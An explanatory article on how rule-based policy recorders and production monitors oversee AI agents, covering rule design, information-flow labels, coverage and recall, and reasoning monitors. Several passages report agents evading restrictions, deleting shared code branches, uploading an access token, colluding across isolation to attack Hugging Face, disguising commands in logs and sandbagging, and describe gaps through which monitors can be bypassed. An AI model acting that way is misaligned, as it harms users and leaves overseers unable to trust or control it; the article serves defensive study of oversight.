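# Rule-based policy recorders and production monitoring for AI agents: what each detects, misses and can prove

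## What are policy recorders and production monitors for AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. It can send an email, run a command or change a database itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Two kinds of system watch what agents do. A rule-based policy recorder checks each action against fixed rules, logs the decision and often blocks whatever breaks a rule. A production monitor reviews what deployed agents do, usually with a second language model and some human reviewers, and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

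Suppose a customer asks a shop why a refund is late, and an employee passes the question to an agent. The agent first proposes to read the customer's file. Software around the model fetches the file and adds it to the model's input. The agent then proposes an email, with an address and text, and the software sends it. Each proposal is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments for it. A run is everything the agent read, reasoned and did on the task, in order. Research papers also call it a trajectory, a trace or an execution path.

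*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes two features that make agent runs hard to police. The model picks each step as it goes, so the same agent may do the same task differently next time, and what it reads early in a run feeds into its later steps. Reading a customer file and sending email are both ordinary work for the refund agent. But an email to an outsider after the agent has read the file may be a leak, and an inspector who looked at either step alone would miss it.

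### Rules and readers

A rule-based recorder sits outside the agent, typically between the tool call and the tool. *AgentSpec* (2025), an early system of this type, uses rules with three parts: a triggering event (the agent is about to make a payment), a condition (the amount exceeds a threshold) and an enforcement step (the user must confirm). A rule for the refund agent might forbid any email to an outside address once the agent has opened a customer file, unless the address belongs to that customer. The recorder derives its verdict mechanically from the rule and the facts fed into it. Kaptein and colleagues treat this as essential, because an auditor with the same run and rules can then reproduce every decision.

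A production monitor interprets what an agent is doing, so nobody has to write down each forbidden pattern beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one used with an internal model that worked alone for long periods. After the model repeatedly got around its restrictions, the company added a monitor that checks the whole run so far for signs that the model is evading a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

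Products mix the two approaches. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model makes most of the approval decisions that users once made by hand. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first allow file reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder without review, and the model then checks the rest, such as shell commands and web requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, though users can switch it off, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

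### Recording, detecting and preventing

Monitoring covers three separate jobs. Recording means keeping an account of what the agent did. Detecting means judging that some part of it broke a rule or did harm. Preventing means stopping the action before it takes effect. In the refund case, a log line with the time and address of the email is a record, even if nobody ever reads it. A reviewer who notices on Friday that Tuesday's email went to a stranger has detected a leak. Preventing the leak would have required a check that held the email back on Tuesday.

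Which of these jobs a system can do depends on when it checks the agent's actions. A synchronous check runs before an action takes effect, while the agent waits for the result, and an asynchronous check runs on the log afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues rank synchronous checking higher because a later review can detect a violation but cannot undo it. They also note that an organisation can sometimes only review actions later, for instance when it rents an agent from a supplier that provides logs but no way to intervene.

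How much the difference matters depends on the action. Nobody can recall a sent email, but a programmer can reverse a bad edit to a file under version control, which is why Anthropic lets edits inside the project through unchecked. Some monitors fall in between. OpenAI's can pause a run halfway, which prevents the remaining steps but doesn't undo the earlier ones. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds an action's outside effects in a staging area and later releases or refuses them. The agent must then be told of any refusal, or it will continue as if a refused email had been sent.

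Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling simulated customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation, because they turned to other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study. In a case reported in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), rule checks at the moment of action raised the share of tasks completed, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted records that the agent needed later. The effect of blocking on task completion therefore probably depends a good deal on what the agent does after a refusal.

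### Other names, and an older standard

The terminology varies. Kaptein and colleagues call the rule-checking component a policy engine. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses "gates" and "guardrails" for checks that can block, rewrite or escalate an action before it executes. Others use "guard" or "reference monitor". The wider field is called runtime verification, which *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) defines as monitoring an execution against a specification while the system runs. These terms don't reliably show whether a verdict comes from a rule or a model, so readers have to check how each system reaches it. Ray's gates may act on a fallible model's score, and GuardAgent has a second agent write the checking code.

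"Reference monitor" is the one term with a strict meaning, and it is much older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Guarding the building does not help against a user who has a legitimate account and writes hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that a single mechanism should check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

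- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can defeat it.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A later passage on certifying such a system adds that users must not be able to circumvent the mechanism, which many accounts now list as a fourth requirement. Anderson found that real products failed these requirements. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the mechanism either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were too many to examine fully.

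Several agent systems claim to meet this standard. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) is the only connection between the model and its tools, runs as a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and has four layers of fixed rules that a tester can examine one at a time. Its log is hash-chained, meaning each entry depends on the one before, so later alterations can be detected. But every call passes through the monitor only if the operator has closed all other routes. An agent that can write code may be able to contact a service directly, and Kaptein and colleagues call complete interception "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant".

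*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system, watching what it does there, and keeping the results only if the rules allow them. Its rules are written in a language that lets a computer check proofs about them. The guarantee still depends on the operating-system kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy all working correctly, and a modern kernel is many times the size of the one Anderson judged too big. A language model used as a monitor is even further from meeting the third requirement, because no known method of testing covers everything it might read.

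### Coverage, recall and false positives

In practice, a recorder or monitor may be invoked for only part of an agent's activity. Coverage is the share of that activity it observes, regardless of how accurate its verdicts are. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and eight places or arrangements in which an operator can put a check. A gateway in front of the tool servers inspects only the calls that pass through it. Checks built into the agent's own software catch more, but they can't follow a program that keeps running after the tool call that started it has finished. By the paper's analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every check outside the operating-system kernel. A check in the kernel covers nearly all activity but doesn't capture the content of messages. The paper's test runs exercised only four of the paths,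 so most of the analysis rests on reasoning about designs.

Two further measures describe the verdicts. Recall, or catch rate, is the share of harmful actions or runs that the system catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags or blocks. An invented count shows how the three fit together. Some agents take 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
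|---|---|---|---|
| Seen and flagged | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Seen, not flagged | 3 | 769 | 772 |
| Not seen | 5 | 195 | 200 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The monitor sees 800 of the 1,000 actions, so its coverage is 80%. It catches 12 of the 15 harmful actions it sees, which its developer could fairly report as 80% recall, but this is only 60% of all 20 harmful actions. It also flags 16 of the 785 harmless actions it sees, a false-positive rate of about 2%. More than half of its 28 alerts are still false, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

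A published rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Sistla and colleagues report 100% recall, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on two sets of programming tasks. Those figures cover only the runs that their system can trace, and they exclude attacks that can be detected only by understanding the content. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls. Because that rate is per call, a run with 250 such calls would have one wrongful block on average. The classifier also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, but the true rate is quite uncertain because the sample is so small.

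### What can go wrong

Seven threats recur in the literature. Some are causes of bad behaviour and others are forms of it, so a single incident may fall under several.

- Prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Kaptein and colleagues describe a support ticket whose text leads a customer-service agent to disclose account data.

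- Forbidden or excessive actions. The agent does something off limits, or goes further than the user wished, often while trying to help. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

- Leaks built from several permitted steps. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site. It then copies a confidential inventory over the report and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, and only the history in between makes the second one a leak.

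- Harm inside a permitted action. An agent with permission to edit code inserts a flaw, or an agent with permission to send email puts private details in the text. Ray contrasts a daily cap on transfers, which a program can check by adding up amounts, with a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. The ban needs a judgement about what the text contains, and whoever or whatever makes that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

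- Violations spread over several agents or runs. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share information. Each keeps to its own permissions, and the breach arises when one passes work to the other. A real case came in July 2026, during a test at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

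- Deliberately poor work. The agent performs worse than it could and passes the result off as its best effort, say by writing feeble tests for a program that it ought to examine closely. Every tool call may be permitted, and the damage lies in what the agent left undone.

- Activity that is unseen or falsely recorded. An action may take a path that no check covers, or the log may show something other than what happened. In the same incident, agents worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An asynchronous reviewer who has only the transcript would take the false command for the real one.

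## How does a rule-based recorder decide whether an action may run?

Suppose the refund agent has read a customer's file and now proposes to send an email to an outside address. A rule-based recorder intercepts this tool call before it reaches the mail software and gathers the facts its rules refer to. It then evaluates the rules and either lets the call run, blocks it, asks a person, or substitutes a different action. It writes a log entry in every case.

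### One call, step by step

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, spell out this sequence for a program that runs agents on a user's own computer. The program first puts the model's proposal into a standard form, with the tool's name, its arguments, an identifier that ties later log entries to the same call, and notes on the tool, such as whether it can only read. A malformed proposal goes back to the model as an error. Every other proposal passes through a fixed series of checks, which ends as soon as one of them gives an answer:

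1. hard-coded prohibitions on the most dangerous actions
2. the user's chosen mode (in read-only mode, any tool that can change something fails here)
3. prohibitions that apply to this run alone
4. rules from the user or from the application that hosts the agent
5. rules that come with the chosen mode
6. the tool's own default, which is either to ask the user or to run

The recorder checks prohibitions on the current run before the user's own rules, so a user's broad permission for file edits cannot override them. Among the user's rules, the first match decides, so swapping two lines can turn a refusal into an approval. Tether, Sistla and colleagues' system for trying out commands in a disposable copy of the file system, avoids this problem because an action fails if any matching rule denies it, whatever order the rules are in.

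Systems also differ on actions that no rule covers. Agentao runs them unless the tool itself calls for confirmation. AgentCore, an agent-hosting service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), refuses them. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a request there needs at least one rule that permits it and none that forbids it. A forgotten permission therefore shows up as a stalled task in AgentCore, whereas the only sign of a forgotten prohibition in Agentao may be an action that nobody meant to allow.

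When the decision is to ask the user, Agentao shows them the call and runs it only if they approve. After a refusal, the model receives a message and can try something else. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), the message also names the rule and quotes the sentence of written policy behind it, so that the agent can revise its plan. An agent under an attacker's influence sees the same message, so the rule has to work even against an attacker who has read it. Sistla and colleagues assume such an attacker in their design.

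The check can run in several places. *AgentSpec* hooks into the agent's own loop before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. AWS puts the check in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* specifies a single enforcement point for all governed actions, which returns an allow-or-deny decision and data for an audit.

Agentao logs a decision for every valid call that the model attempts. For every call that runs, the log must also contain a start event followed by an end event. A start event with no earlier decision would show that a call bypassed the check. Kaptein and colleagues want each entry to also include the agent's identity, the steps so far, any state used in applying the rules, the proposed action, its score and the response, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. AWS also offers a log-only setting, which records the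 decision a rule would have produced but blocks nothing, so operators can observe a new rule on live traffic before enforcing it.

### The form of a rule

*AgentSpec* shows the basic pattern of trigger, condition and response. In its running example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. Transfers to this Bob are routine, but the agent might one day pick a new colleague with the same name. The rule reads:

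```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is a proposed transfer. The condition is that the recipient is not a family member (the exclamation mark means "not"), and the response is to show the transfer to the user. A rule with several conditions takes effect only if all of them hold.

The condition is the hardest part of a rule to get right. Somebody has to write the small program behind `is_to_family_member`, and the rule is only as accurate as that program. AgentSpec's condition for destructive commands looks for commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. For a household robot, a rule on pouring uses a list of things that may get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant but cannot pour liquid onto a laptop.

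Tests like these check the form of an action, which is an imperfect guide to whether it is harmful. In one AgentSpec experiment, the rules flagged 24 programs that rebuilt stored Python objects by a method known to be risky. The researchers inspected the programs and judged all 24 harmless.

The effect of such a false alarm depends on the chosen response. AgentSpec has four: stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action, or return the problem to the model for another attempt. Stopping would have blocked all 24 harmless programs, while asking would have interrupted the user 24 times. A preset action lets a rule change the agent's behaviour. In the version for self-driving cars, for example, one rule resets the distances the car keeps when following, yielding and overtaking if a vehicle is within ten metres. Returning the problem to the model is a weaker safeguard because, although the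 rule still triggers automatically, a language model chooses what happens next and may choose badly.

A rule also needs to produce a sensible decision when a fact is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which forbids a call while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks a call until some condition holds. For the refund email, a prohibition could forbid sending if the address is on a list of known fraudsters, and a precondition could permit sending only once the address matches the customer's record. If both lookups fail, the prohibition lets the email out because nothing shows that the address is on the list, but the precondition holds it back because nothing shows that the address matches the record. NOMOS therefore favours preconditions for anything that concerns confirmation or authorisation.

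### From one action to the whole run

Ordinary access control is a list of which agents may use which tools. The refund agent needs permission both to read customer files and to send email, and once it has both, access control cannot tell a helpful reply from a leak. Kaptein and colleagues treat such lists as a special case of a more general policy function:

`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

Here A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner. P is the path so far, meaning every completed step with its input and output. The proposed action is s\*, which has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is a state that the recorder shares across all of an organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that running the action would violate the policy. Access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns exactly 0 or 1.

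Each input makes further rules possible. A rule can use the path to require human approval before any external action. It can use the action's input to compare the address on an email with the customer's. The shared state makes it possible to keep a bank's advisory and trading agents from exchanging information. When an agent opens data from one side of the barrier, the recorder notes this in the shared state, and a rule can then stop that agent from accessing the other side. The agent's identity can include a fingerprint of its definition, so the recorder can refuse to start an agent whose instructions or tools have changed since registration.

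A run may have thousands of steps, so in practice the recorder can keep a short summary and update it after each step instead of rereading the whole run. For most of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the summary only needs to include the highest sensitivity of any data touched, whether an approval has occurred and the number of steps so far.

A rule-based recorder requires a deterministic decision function, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. Otherwise, nobody could reproduce a decision from the log or state what the recorder guarantees. The agent remains unpredictable, so two runs of the same task may get different verdicts, but only if the agent takes different steps.

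A deterministic function can still return a probability. One example policy rates data by sensitivity and scores any external message by taking the highest rating among the data the agent has accessed and dividing it by the top of the scale. If the agent has read data rated 3 out of 4, an outgoing email scores 0.75, and repeating the calculation always gives the same result. To combine the scores of several policies, the recorder subtracts each score from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1. With a second policy at 0.2, the total is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8), or 0.8. A separate decision function then turns the total into a response, such as blocking the action or asking for approval.

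These numbers don't support strong conclusions. The 0.75 is a ratio of sensitivity ratings, not a measurement showing that three in four such emails break a rule. The formula for combining scores is exact only if the policies fail independently, but two rules about outgoing data will often fire together. Kaptein and colleagues list risk calibration as an open problem, though they expect most real policies to be simple yes-or-no thresholds. Determinism makes a wrong verdict repeatable, which makes the mistake easier to find but doesn't prevent it.

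The scheme also allows calls to a second language model. Each call counts as another step in the path, and its output is recorded. A fixed rule can then use that output, and an auditor can replay the rule on the recorded output even though the model might produce a different one if called again.

A programmer can write conditions about past events in custom code for each application, but *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues for a reusable language instead. The AWS product uses one called Dogwood. A sample policy permits a share sale only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the previous hour. Other conditions can count earlier events, add up amounts, or require that something has held since a given event.

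The details of what counts as history turn out to matter a good deal:

- Dogwood conditions in AgentCore look back at most 24 hours and see only one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so a limit of ten transfers per session starts again from zero when the caller opens a new one.
- The service records a denied action as an error. A rule that looks for a completed approval will never find one if another rule blocked the approval step.
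- A completed action enters the history only when its response arrives. AWS therefore advises developers to wait for the approval before requesting the sale, since an agent that issues both at once may find the sale refused.

*Sapien* (2026) instead describes the permitted runs. A policy is a pattern for a whole sequence of tool calls, and a new call may run only if the calls so far plus the new one could still begin a permitted sequence. For the refund agent, the pattern might be a customer lookup, then any number of file reads, then one email to the address the lookup returned. Any other call is blocked, even if nobody thought to forbid it. This suits routine work, but the owner of an open-ended task can't write down a pattern for it beforehand. For such tasks, Sapien leaves gaps in the policy, which the system fills with generated sub-policies during the run. It can also have a language-model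 classifier judge some conditions, and those verdicts don't come from a fixed rule.

### Labels that follow the data

Tracking copies through a list of past events is awkward. If the agent copies a secret into a second file, and that file into a third, a rule has to reconstruct the chain from the log. Information-flow labels avoid this search because each copy inherits the label of the original. The leaked inventory example in Sistla and colleagues shows how this works command by command.

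The inventory, `data/servers.csv`, is initially labeled Sensitive, and the status report, `scratch/report.txt`, is initially labeled Public. The outside site is GitHub. The simplified policy has one rule, which allows an upload only if the file's label is no higher than Public.

| Command | What Tether observes | Report's label before | Report's label after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | A read of the report, then a connection to GitHub | Public | Public | Allow |
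| Copy the inventory over the report | A read of the inventory, then a write to the report | Public | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | A read of the report, then a connection to GitHub | Sensitive | Sensitive | Refuse |

No rule covers copying, so the copy goes through by default. But Tether replaces the report's label with the source file's label. When the agent repeats the upload, the rule blocks it because of the new label. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, Tether transfers the label both times and the same rule blocks the upload. The agent can still upload a status file copied from a public template, because its label stays Public.

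Sistla and colleagues also tried to write the policy in other languages. Cedar, on which Dogwood builds, evaluates each request alone, so a rule that allows the harmless upload also allows the leak. Dogwood can catch a single copy by checking the history, but each longer chain of copies needs another rule. With three different tools that can copy a file, covering chains of up to three copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns, and a chain of four evades them all. A broader rule that forbids uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory would catch chains of any length, but it would also block the harmless copy of the template.

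This comparison comes from the designers of a rival system. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an alternative to labels. Its system, FORGE, records which events depend on which others, and its rules can follow a chain of these dependencies to any length, including across several agents. Like labels, this method works only if the recorder knows what each action did with the data.

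It is hard to tell from a command's text what the command will do. For example, `python tidy.py` doesn't show which files the script opens. However, a program ordinarily reaches files and the network through system calls, which are requests to the operating system that can be observed from outside the program. Tether runs the command and records its system calls, such as those that open a file, read, write or connect to a server. It then reduces them to 11 abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". A Python script that reads the inventory and writes it into the report therefore produces the same "copy" action as the standard copying command, however the programmer wrote the script.

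The disposable copy of the file system keeps file changes from taking effect before Tether has checked them against the rules, and a local proxy holds every outgoing request until it has been checked too. Some mechanisms move data without the usual read and write calls, and for now Tether blocks programs from using them.

System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not which bytes ended up where. Working out the true flow is impossible in general, so Tether assumes a flow wherever one could have happened. If a script reads the inventory and then writes only today's date into the report, Tether treats the date as if it came from the inventory and marks the report Sensitive. This approach produces some false alarms but avoids missing a leak through the files that Tether tracks.

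Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, which is the text the model can see. Copying a file doesn't change this label, because the content never reaches the model. But if a command reads a sensitive file and then prints anything, Tether raises the label, on the assumption that the model has now seen the file. A search of the whole disk opens any secret files on it, so it raises the label even when the results contain nothing from those files.

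This can block ordinary work. The fuller version of the upload rule uses the higher of the file's label and the context's label. After an agent displays the inventory for a legitimate check, it can no longer upload even an untouched report to GitHub. None of the 11 actions lowers the context's label, so the restriction lasts for the rest of the run. Sistla and colleagues note that a policy could include an action that lowers a label, though theirs did not need one. Someone would then have to decide when lowering the label is safe, which usually depends on what the content means.

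### Where the facts come from

Labels also need a starting value. In Tether, an operator lists file names and patterns with their labels, and in the example policy any file that matches nothing on the list starts as Public. The rules would then allow a confidential file to leave the company if the operator forgot to list it. Other rules depend on facts such as whether the user has confirmed a payment, who owns an account, or what address the shop has on file. If a recorder takes these facts from the wrong source, it can approve a theft even when it applies every rule correctly.

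The agent's own statements are the most dangerous source of facts for a recorder. Suppose a prompt injection in a support ticket leads the agent to write that the user has approved a transfer. If the recorder accepted that statement as fact, the attacker would have supplied both the request and the permission for it. Yu and colleagues therefore let NOMOS take facts only from the fields of results that tools returned and from messages that the user sent, never from the agent's claims.

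They also accept each confirmation only once. If a user approves a change and the attempt fails, the agent must ask again before it retries. Otherwise, it could alter the details with each retry and end up far from what the user agreed to.

An example rule from AWS relies on a tool result. It permits a transfer only to an account number that a balance lookup returned within the past hour, so the agent cannot pay an account number that it made up or copied from a web page. But if the lookup tool answers for any account at all, an agent under an attacker's control can look up the attacker's account and then pay it.

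A genuine tool result can still contain an attacker's words. For example, the refund agent's ticket system may correctly return a ticket that reads "please use my new address", but a stranger may have written it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* identifies this as a general weakness of history-based rules, because they depend on content that an attacker may be able to alter. It concludes that a recorder needs reliable information about where each fact came from before such rules can work.

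Yu and colleagues ran simulated banking tasks, some of which contained planted attacks. One rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who already appeared in the account's transaction history. An account number in a bill did not count, because anyone can write a bill. Across 288 tests with attacks, the rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in eight of those tests, the agent made a payment that the attacker had requested, which the rule allowed because the recipient was already in the transaction history. The rule also blocked a legitimate payment when the user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in that bill.

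*LEANGUARD* (2026) is stricter and does not accept text in tool outputs as evidence. The recorder checks each call against a snapshot of the underlying records and its own journal of earlier events. When an action needs consent, the customer confirms it on a trusted screen. The agent then proposes the call again, and the recorder allows it once and enters it in the journal. For the refund email, such a recorder would ignore the address in the ticket and look up the one in the customer database, so it would need its own access to that database. An attacker who had already persuaded the shop to change the address on file would still receive the email.

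## How does a production monitor turn agent activity into an alert?

Suppose a stranger files a ticket asking the refund agent to change the email address on a customer's record, and the agent does so, then emails the customer's details to the new address. The email passes a recorder's address check, but a production monitor that reads the whole run could flag the two steps together as possible theft. A company's agents may complete millions of runs, but people can read only a few, so much of a monitor's design concerns how to choose which runs people read.

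### From a finished run to a human reviewer

A typical pipeline has six steps. Software collects the runs, a check that uses little compute picks out those that need a closer look, a stronger model reviews them, the system gives each suspicious run a severity score, people read the worst ones, and somebody responds. Companies often merge or skip steps.

In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor runs on a strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and reads the full conversation, including user and developer messages, the agent's replies and reasoning, and every tool call with its output. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from bespoke or local set-ups, was not monitored. These agents are sensitive because they can read the code and documentation behind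 the company's safeguards and sometimes try to change them.

OpenAI's monitor looks for agent behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of it ending, gives suspicious ones a category and a severity level, and alerts the teams that investigate. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. The alerts went to the safety oversight and security incident teams, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

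People see only the runs that the monitor flags. This protects employees' privacy but makes it hard to count the harmful runs that the monitor misses, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet do so confidently. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is weak evidence of high recall because employees report only what they notice.

An alert can lead to a change in the agent as well as an investigation. In one case, the wording of the agent's standing instructions had encouraged it to work around a restriction, so OpenAI rewrote the instructions. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop. OpenAI suggests that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before actions take effect.

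Reading everything with a strong model is expensive. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe a common compromise, in which developers run cheap monitors broadly and reserve strong ones for riskier activity. Anthropic also samples its internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that month, gives these rates:

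| Internal traffic | Monitor and what it reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Opus 4.6, output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Opus 4.8, input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, input and output | 0.2% |
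| Everything else | Opus 4.8, input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review.

Sampling caps recall. If the only sign of harm is a single call in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading it, however accurately it classifies the calls it reads.

Each later step can lose cases too. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful runs, an automatic filter keeps 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the runs they see, the pipeline catches about 65% of harmful runs (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are invented, and real ones for the later steps are scarce. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its pipeline, and it sometimes updates filters without measuring the effect on recall.

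### Rare harm and false alarms

Companies accept these losses because a pipeline without filters would produce more alerts than its reviewers could read. If 100 of 1,000,000 runs are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. Fewer than one alert in 100 comes from a harmful run, and a team that reads 50 alerts a week would need almost four years to read them all.

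Better recall barely changes this. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful runs would still produce about 100 false alerts for every true one. The false-positive rate matters much more:

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

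OpenAI's numbers suggest that very low false-positive rates are achievable for serious alerts. At least ten million runs produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, so the false-positive rate at that level was at most about 0.01%, even if every alert was false. But a monitor can also achieve a low rate by flagging very little, and ruling that out here would require a measurement of recall.

The usual way to reduce false alerts is to review the flagged runs a second time. If the second reviewer also had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice, more false alerts would probably remain because the two reviewers are likely to make related mistakes. If one model mistakes an authorised security test for an attack, another probably will too. Severity scores let people start with the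 cases that could do the most damage.

### Checking an action before it runs

Unlike OpenAI's monitor, Claude Code's auto mode judges actions while the agent waits, so it has to be quick. It also reads much less than OpenAI's monitor does. Anthropic built it partly because users were accepting 93% of permission requests, and many had stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

Fixed rules first let routine actions through without sending them to the classifier, the model that makes the approval decisions. When a user turns on auto mode, the software suspends any very broad permissions they have set, such as one for all Python commands, because these would let the commands most capable of damage bypass the classifier.

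The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the second reviews the same material, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but let a few more dangerous actions through.

The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 plain-language rules about what to block, along with exceptions and a description of which systems to trust. Users can change all three. A fixed part of the instructions requires the classifier to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier has to consider what the script does. It also has to treat anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of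 them.

Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations and reasoning because they might lead the classifier to approve something wrongly. It removes tool outputs because they are the main route for prompt injection. A separate check scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the outputs appear to contain hidden instructions.

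Because of this protection, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another, because the second agent receives the first one's instruction as though it came from a user. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews everything the second agent did before the results go back.

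The agent receives each refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the run. A false alarm therefore usually means that the agent has to try once more, whereas a false alarm from OpenAI's monitor takes up an investigator's time.

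OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections the agent can use. A separate reviewing agent examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

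The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of dangerous overeager actions in a synthetic test, and 99.3% of attempts to steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code through prompt injection. But it does not see what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden intentions could do harm there or make a request that looks innocent, so they recommend also monitoring the agent's reasoning.

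### What the agent's reasoning adds

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR tested how much reading this text helps a monitor. Each agent received a main task, plus a side task to complete without alerting the monitor. The six main tasks ranged from looking up a vote count to a long machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks included copying a phrase into a file and installing software with a known security flaw.

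The monitor was told only about the main task. It read the run and gave a probability that the agent was pursuing something else. METR set the alert threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger an alert.

When GPT-5 completed the side task at its high reasoning setting, monitors that could read its reasoning caught 80% of the runs, compared with 52% for monitors that could not. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 78% and 72%. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may explain the smaller gain, although monitors also caught more of its runs without reading the reasoning. METR originally published a larger gain for GPT-5 and corrected the figures in July 2026, so claims of an improvement of more than 50 percentage points are out of date.

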